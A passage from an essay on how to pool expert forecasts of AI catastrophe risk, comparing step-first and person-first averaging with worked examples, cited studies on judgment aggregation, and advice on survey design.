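However, the table assumes that each option works equally well in both worlds, which is unlikely. Safeguards might remove 90% of the risk if AI is slow and correctable but only 10% if it is fast and uncorrectable. Their average effectiveness is 50%, so an analyst who multiplied the pooled risk by the pooled effectiveness would expect them to remove about 16 percentage points of risk. Calculated within each worldview and then averaged, the reduction is only 3.3 points, and the expected loss with safeguards rises to 34.2,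 which is worse than doing nothing. This is the same covariance problem, now between the risk and the effectiveness of the remedy. It arises even if the risk is pooled correctly, so the analyst needs to evaluate each policy within each worldview before averaging.

A policy can even help if one worldview is right and do harm if the other is. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), argues that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The benefits at stake can also differ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that scenarios with the same probability of catastrophe can lead to different economic growth and social welfare.

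These are good reasons to report each cluster of forecasters separately, as the study of sceptical and concerned forecasters did. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland average 36.8% person-first and 36.4% step-first, and the other seven who answered every question average 3.9% and 2.8%. The order of pooling matters much less within the two groups than across all nine reviewers.

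This split is somewhat artificial, since sorting people by their totals will produce a high group and a low group on any panel that disagrees. A better method would be to sort them by their answers to separate questions about how AI works, such as Field's statements about tools and agents, and then check whether their risk estimates also cluster.

Reporting by cluster also makes it easier to find policies that don't depend on who is right. Sarma and colleagues recommend testing a strategy against the different positions instead of trying to decide which one is right. They favour investments that are useful in every scenario, such as government expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. The joint essay in Asterisk, written by people who disagree profoundly about the long-term future, supports independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and keeping current AI systems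 from autonomously controlling critical infrastructure. Their agreement on these measures is probably more useful to a legislator than the average of their risk estimates.

But the measures that people with different worldviews agree on tend to be cheap, and someone with the fast view may think they are nowhere near enough. Sarma and colleagues also warn that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready in time if AGI arrives very soon. A government considering a moratorium still has to decide how much credence each worldview deserves, and leaving the pooled figure out of a report only passes that decision on to the reader.

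A report can make that decision easier by giving each cluster's total and the credences at which the best choice changes. In the original table, where every policy works equally well in both worlds, safeguards are best for anyone who gives the fast view between about 15% and 58% credence. Below that range, passing no new rules is best, and above it, a moratorium is best. Many people who couldn't defend a precise credence could still say with some confidence which of these three ranges theirs falls in.

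## When pooling each step first can be defended

Pooling each step first can be defended when forecasters know a lot about one step and little about the next, or when those who give high probabilities throughout may just be pessimistic. Person-first pooling suits forecasters whose answers are right or wrong together, as they might be if each person held a different worldview.

### Different experts for different steps

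Suppose an economist and an engineer answer two of Carlsmith's questions. The economist has studied incentives and puts that step at 80%, but guesses 20% for alignment difficulty. The engineer guesses 40% for incentives, but has good reasons for putting alignment difficulty at 60%. Someone who knew which answers were guesses would multiply 80% by 60% and get 48%. Step-first pooling gives 24%, and person-first pooling gives 20%.

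Step-first pooling hardly helps here because whoever is guessing at a step still has half the weight. The argument from expertise is really an argument for weighting people differently at each step.

Differences in expertise provide a stronger argument against reweighting. Suppose an alignment specialist gives 10% for timelines and 20% for alignment difficulty, while a specialist in computer hardware gives 90% and 80%. Person-first pooling gives 37%. In effect, the alignment specialist gets only a tenth of the weight on alignment because they gave a low probability for timelines, which depend on hardware. If each person is right about their own field, the answer is 90% × 20%, or 18%, which is much closer to the step-first figure of 25%. Reweighting assumes that someone who misjudged the first step has probably misjudged the second as well, which is doubtful when the steps draw on different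 kinds of knowledge.

In some fields, analysts give each part of a problem to a different panel. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) describes a system in which each panel accepts the other panels' judgments about the parts assigned to them. *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (2018) states the principle behind such systems, that each panel should supply beliefs only about its own domain. Dividing the work is also practical because, according to *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015), specialists revise their models so often that a single model of everything is usually unsuitable.

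The resulting total can be outside the range of the experts' own totals. The economist's answers multiply to 16% and the engineer's to 24%, so no average of those totals could reach 48%. This is reasonable if each would defer to the other, but it limits what other properties the analyst can require of the pooling method. Dietrich and List's theorem that leads to a weighted arithmetic mean on basic events also requires each person's weight to be the same for every event, if certain logical links connect the events and the group must preserve some unanimous judgments.

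One of their examples has three claims: carbon dioxide passes a threshold, passing it would make Arctic summers ice-free, and Arctic summers are ice-free. A chemist is sure of the first and rejects the other two, while an ice specialist is sure of the second and rejects the other two. A group that followed each specialist in their own field would be certain of the first two claims and would have to accept the third, which both experts reject. In a risk chain, any set of step probabilities is coherent, so the theorem doesn't rule out different weights at each step. The conflict returns only if the analyst also wants the total to be an average of the experts' totals.

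Using separate panels can also hide a cause that affects several steps. Suppose half of each panel expects fast AI progress and half expects slow progress. On the timelines panel, those expecting fast progress answer 80% and those expecting slow progress answer 20%. On the alignment panel, the corresponding answers are 90% and 10%. Multiplying the two panels' averages gives 25%. But if advanced AI arrives in time, progress was probably fast, so the alignment panel's average should move towards 90%. Multiplying the probabilities separately for fast and slow progress, then averaging the results, gives 37%. Because nobody has answered both questions, the analyst can't detect this problem by checking whether forecasters' answers covary.

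The remedy is to make the common cause explicit and ask each panel for its answers under both fast and slow progress. Manderson and Goudie (2022), in *Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding*, develop a formal version for statistical models that share quantities with their neighbours in a chain. In one example, which estimates the population of little owls, the model of recaptured birds shares survival rates with the model of population counts, which shares a breeding rate with the model of nest records. They also warn that passing only a single best estimate from one model to the next may make the result overconfident or biased.

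All this assumes that the specialists are better at their own steps. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tested a cybersecurity expert by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities the expert was reviewing, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. They tested only one person, but a similar exercise could show which steps each member of an AI risk panel knows well.

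### Random errors, moods and worldviews

Another defence of pooling each step first is that people's errors cancel within each step before multiplication compounds them. To test this, suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and each has a true probability of 60% if the earlier ones have happened. The true risk is then 4.7%.

In the first case, the errors are random. At each step, every forecaster is equally likely to answer 40%, 60% or 80%, regardless of their other answers. In the second case, the errors come from mood. A third of the forecasters answer 40% at every step, a third 60% and a third 80%. The table shows the results for a very large panel.

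| Average | Order | Random errors | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Step-first | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | Person-first | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Median | Step-first | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Median | Person-first | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Step-first | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Person-first | 3.7% | 4.0% |

If the errors are random and the pooling uses arithmetic means, both orders give the right answer on average. Errors compound within each person's total, but the totals that are too high balance those that are too low. Step-first pooling is slightly more reliable in a small panel. With ten people, its typical error is 0.99 percentage points, compared with 1.08 for person-first pooling, which would need about 12 people to do as well.

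Pooling each step first is easier to defend when the forecasts are pooled by taking medians. Multiplying random errors makes many forecasters' totals a little too low and a few much too high, so the median total is about a fifth below the true value. The medians for the individual steps don't have this bias.

The case for pooling each step first is strongest when forecasters' answers differ because of mood. If the optimists and pessimists balance at every step, multiplying the average step probabilities gives the true risk, while averaging each person's total can give an estimate more than twice as high. The covariance between answers then reflects only temperament, and an analyst would be right to remove it.

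However, a panel could give exactly the same answers because its members hold different theories of AI. Suppose there are three theories, each held by a third of the forecasters, and exactly one is right. If each theory is equally likely to be right, the risk is 10.4%, and step-first pooling understates it by more than half. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the forecasters differ because of their moods or their theories.

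A reader who thinks the two explanations are equally likely should average the two results, which gives about 7.5%. For the nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report who answered all six questions, the same reasoning would give 8.4%, halfway between 5.6% and 11.2%. This is a rough compromise, but treating either extreme as certain would be hard to justify.

The example also assumes that the forecasters' moods cancel out, so that their average answer is correct. Neither order of pooling can correct a panel whose answers lean one way. If everyone's answers were ten points lower, at 30%, 50% and 70%, step-first pooling would give 1.6% and person-first pooling 4.5%. The person-first figure would be nearly right, but only because two errors offset each other. If everyone's answers were ten points higher, the figures would be 11.8% and 22.2%.

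Organisers can check whether mood affects the answers by asking forecasters about unrelated risks, such as a recession or a war in the next year. If the people who give high answers on AI are also unusually worried about those risks, mood probably explains part of the pattern. If they aren't, a shared theory is more likely. Asking for reasons also helps, though people can come up with reasons for an answer that came from their mood.

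How sure people are of their answers is less informative. In the cyberattack study that accompanies the methodology paper, Barrett and colleagues checked whether the nine experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some hardly allowed for the possibility that they, rather than the group, were wrong. Experts also made plain mistakes. One estimated a risk factor with AI assistance at a third of its level without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

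### Skipped questions

Step-first pooling can use every answer, even from people who skipped some questions, while person-first pooling needs a total from each person. But using every answer is safe only if the people who skipped a question would have answered it much as the others did.

Suppose five people answer 90% to both of two steps, and another five answer 10% to the first and skip the second because they think the world will never get that far. Averaging the available answers for each step and multiplying the averages gives 50% × 90%, or 45%. If the second group had also answered 10% to the second step, step-first pooling would have given 25% and person-first pooling 41%, so the skipped answers raised the estimate above both.

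Person-first pooling handles the missing answers better here, as it did with Wallace's blank answer. Whatever the missing answers are, the person-first average must be between 40.5% and 45.5%, while the step-first figure could be anywhere from 22.5% to 47.5%. But if the worried people had skipped the second question instead, the person-first average could be anywhere from 0.5% to 45.5%, and the analyst would have to ask them for their answers.

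Formal methods also exist for incomplete panels. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* builds on a proposal by Osherson and Vardi to find the coherent set of probabilities closest to the ones people gave, measured by squared differences. If one person gives the first step 30% and another gives both steps together 50%, the answers conflict, because the two steps together can't be likelier than the first alone. The closest coherent answer is 40% for each. This is the most likely set of true values if everyone's errors are random and independent, so the method depends on the same assumption as the first case in the table above. It is less suitable if people disagree because they hold different theories.

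### Averaging before or after a Bayesian network

In *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions*, Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen (2018) compared the two orders on a much larger model, a Bayesian network of how people find their way around airports. Its 49 nodes represent things like the clarity of signs and the traveller's spatial skills, and there are 58 connections between them. The probabilities came from 99 people who answered an online survey.

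In one version, Farr and colleagues averaged the 99 people's answers for each entry in the network's tables and ran the network once. In the other, they built a separate network for each person, ran all 99 and averaged the results. Both versions gave everyone equal weight.

| Outcome | Averaged before | Averaged after |
|---|---|---|
| Effective wayfinding | 81% | 75% |
| Good human factors | 80% | 71% |
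| Effective communication | 81% | 74% |
| Simple navigation pathway | 69% | 65% |
| Good environmental factors | 77% | 77% |
| Good visual elements | 71% | 82% |

For wayfinding, the chance of failure rises from 19% to 25%, a gap that looks small but would matter to an airport. Which order gives the higher figure also varies by outcome.

More surprisingly, averaging first gives inexperienced travellers a lower chance of effective wayfinding than experienced ones (77% against 81%), while averaging last gives them a higher chance (77% against 75%). The two methods measure different things. In the single network, Farr and colleagues set the traveller's experience to "inexperienced", so the result shows what the whole panel's answers imply about inexperienced travellers. With separate networks, they averaged the results for the 14 respondents who were themselves inexperienced.

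Farr and colleagues see advantages in both methods. A single network is quicker to update and makes it easy to explore hypothetical changes. But its averaged tables no longer reflect any respondent's own model, and the spread of opinion is hard to recover. Separate networks preserve each person's model and show the spread, but they take more work, although computers can run them in parallel.

The study can't show which order is more accurate, because nobody measured how often these travellers found their way. But there is a good argument for averaging last in this case. Farr and colleagues weighted everyone equally because wayfinding is a personal experience. If each network describes a real traveller, the average of the 99 results is the share of those travellers who would succeed, while the averaged tables describe a traveller who may not exist. AI forecasters are all describing the same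 world, so the argument applies to them only if their answers represent rival theories, one of which is right.

### Votes on premises and votes on conclusions

Researchers have studied accuracy more directly for groups that vote yes or no. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz consider a university department that should grant tenure only to candidates who are good enough at both teaching and research. The members can vote on each requirement separately, which resembles step-first pooling, or vote directly on tenure, which resembles person-first pooling.

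In their model, every voter has the same chance of judging each requirement correctly, and all the judgments are independent. Voting on the requirements is always at least as likely as voting directly on tenure to reach the right decision for the right reasons. If only the decision matters, voting on the requirements is still usually more reliable, but voting directly on tenure can be more reliable when the group is small, the voters are not very competent and few candidates meet the requirements.

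Their formulas show that the better method can depend on the size of the group. Suppose voters are right 60% of the time and half of all candidates meet each requirement, independently. Three voters make the right decision 71% of the time by voting on the requirements and 73% by voting directly on tenure. With 101 voters, the figures are 98% and 75%. A voter has only a 36% chance of recognising that a good candidate meets both requirements, so a large group voting on tenure will almost always reject good candidates.

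Small groups do better by voting directly on the conclusion because a voter's errors can cancel. A voter who wrongly approves a candidate's teaching and wrongly rejects their research still votes correctly against tenure. This advantage is doubtful for a panel on catastrophic risk, because in the model a missed catastrophe is no worse than a false alarm. When both requirements are met, three voters recognise this 42% of the time by voting on each requirement and 30% by voting on the conclusion.

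The independence assumption is the main obstacle to applying this model to AI risk. If each voter is either right about both requirements or wrong about both, the two procedures always give the same decision. Forecasters with strong worldviews may be closer to that case than to independence.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also assume that people vote honestly. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, drop that assumption and study voters who all want the right decision but vote strategically to get it. They prove that such a group can achieve in equilibrium, by voting on the premises, anything it can achieve by voting on the outcome. Sometimes voting on the premises allows a better result. In large groups with independent information, the difference between the best results of the two methods almost always becomes very small.

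In the proof, votes on the premises reproduce a vote on the outcome because everyone who wants a "yes" approves a set of premises that leads to "yes", and everyone else approves a set that leads to "no". The group may reach a good decision this way, but its votes on the premises don't reflect what its members believe about them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to publish those votes. A forecaster who cares mainly about the final risk figure could adjust their step probabilities in the same way.

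*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) reports that experiments with robots also favoured voting on premises, but says the accuracy of such procedures is under-explored. None of these results is strong evidence for averaging step probabilities. A vote turns 51% and 99% into the same "yes", so combining premises too early or too late can lose a lot of information. Averaging probabilities keeps more of it, and in the example with random errors, step-first pooling helped only about as much as two extra forecasters in a panel of ten.

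### What to collect and publish

Organisers don't have to choose a pooling order in advance if they collect a complete set of answers from each person. Murray and colleagues kept the same experts for every part of their risk model, partly because estimating one factor helps people estimate others. This took up to a month of part-time work per expert for a single model. They saved some effort by not asking how AI would change steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. An AI risk panel could use a fixed value for any step on which experts in a pilot survey closely agree, since such a step adds almost nothing to the gap between the two orders' results.

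Specialists can share what they know before anyone gives final answers. If the economist and the engineer explain their reasoning and each accepts the other's answer, both will end up with 80% and 60%, and the total will be 48% whether the organisers pool or multiply first. If they still disagree, the organisers will know that they do so even after hearing each other's reasoning. The organisers should fix any extra weight for specialists before the answers arrive, so that nobody can choose the weights to get a preferred total.

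The survey should also ask each forecaster to state a total probability, preferably before they see the product of their step probabilities. Asking half the panel for the total first and the other half for the steps first would show whether question order affects the answers.

Forecasters should then have a chance to reconcile their step probabilities with their total. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, suggest that someone who learns that their beliefs are incoherent may want to move to the closest coherent set. That set is a useful starting point, but the forecaster should make the final choice. Someone who answers 50% and 40% for two steps and 30% for the total could raise the first step to 75%, raise the second to 60%, or lower the total to 20%, and only they know which number they trust least. If they want to leave a gap because the total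 includes other routes to catastrophe, the survey should record that separately.

Publishing each person's answers, without names if necessary, lets readers calculate the result in either order and with any average. It also lets them check for skipped questions, misunderstandings and unusually influential forecasters. If the organisers can't publish individual answers, they should at least publish the results in both orders, using the same average for each.

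If a report has to show one pooled probability for each step beside a person-first total, the safest choice is to use the reweighted averages and label them as reweighted. An analyst who prefers the plain averages should explain why. For example, a different group of specialists may have answered each question, or there may be evidence that mood explains the covariance.
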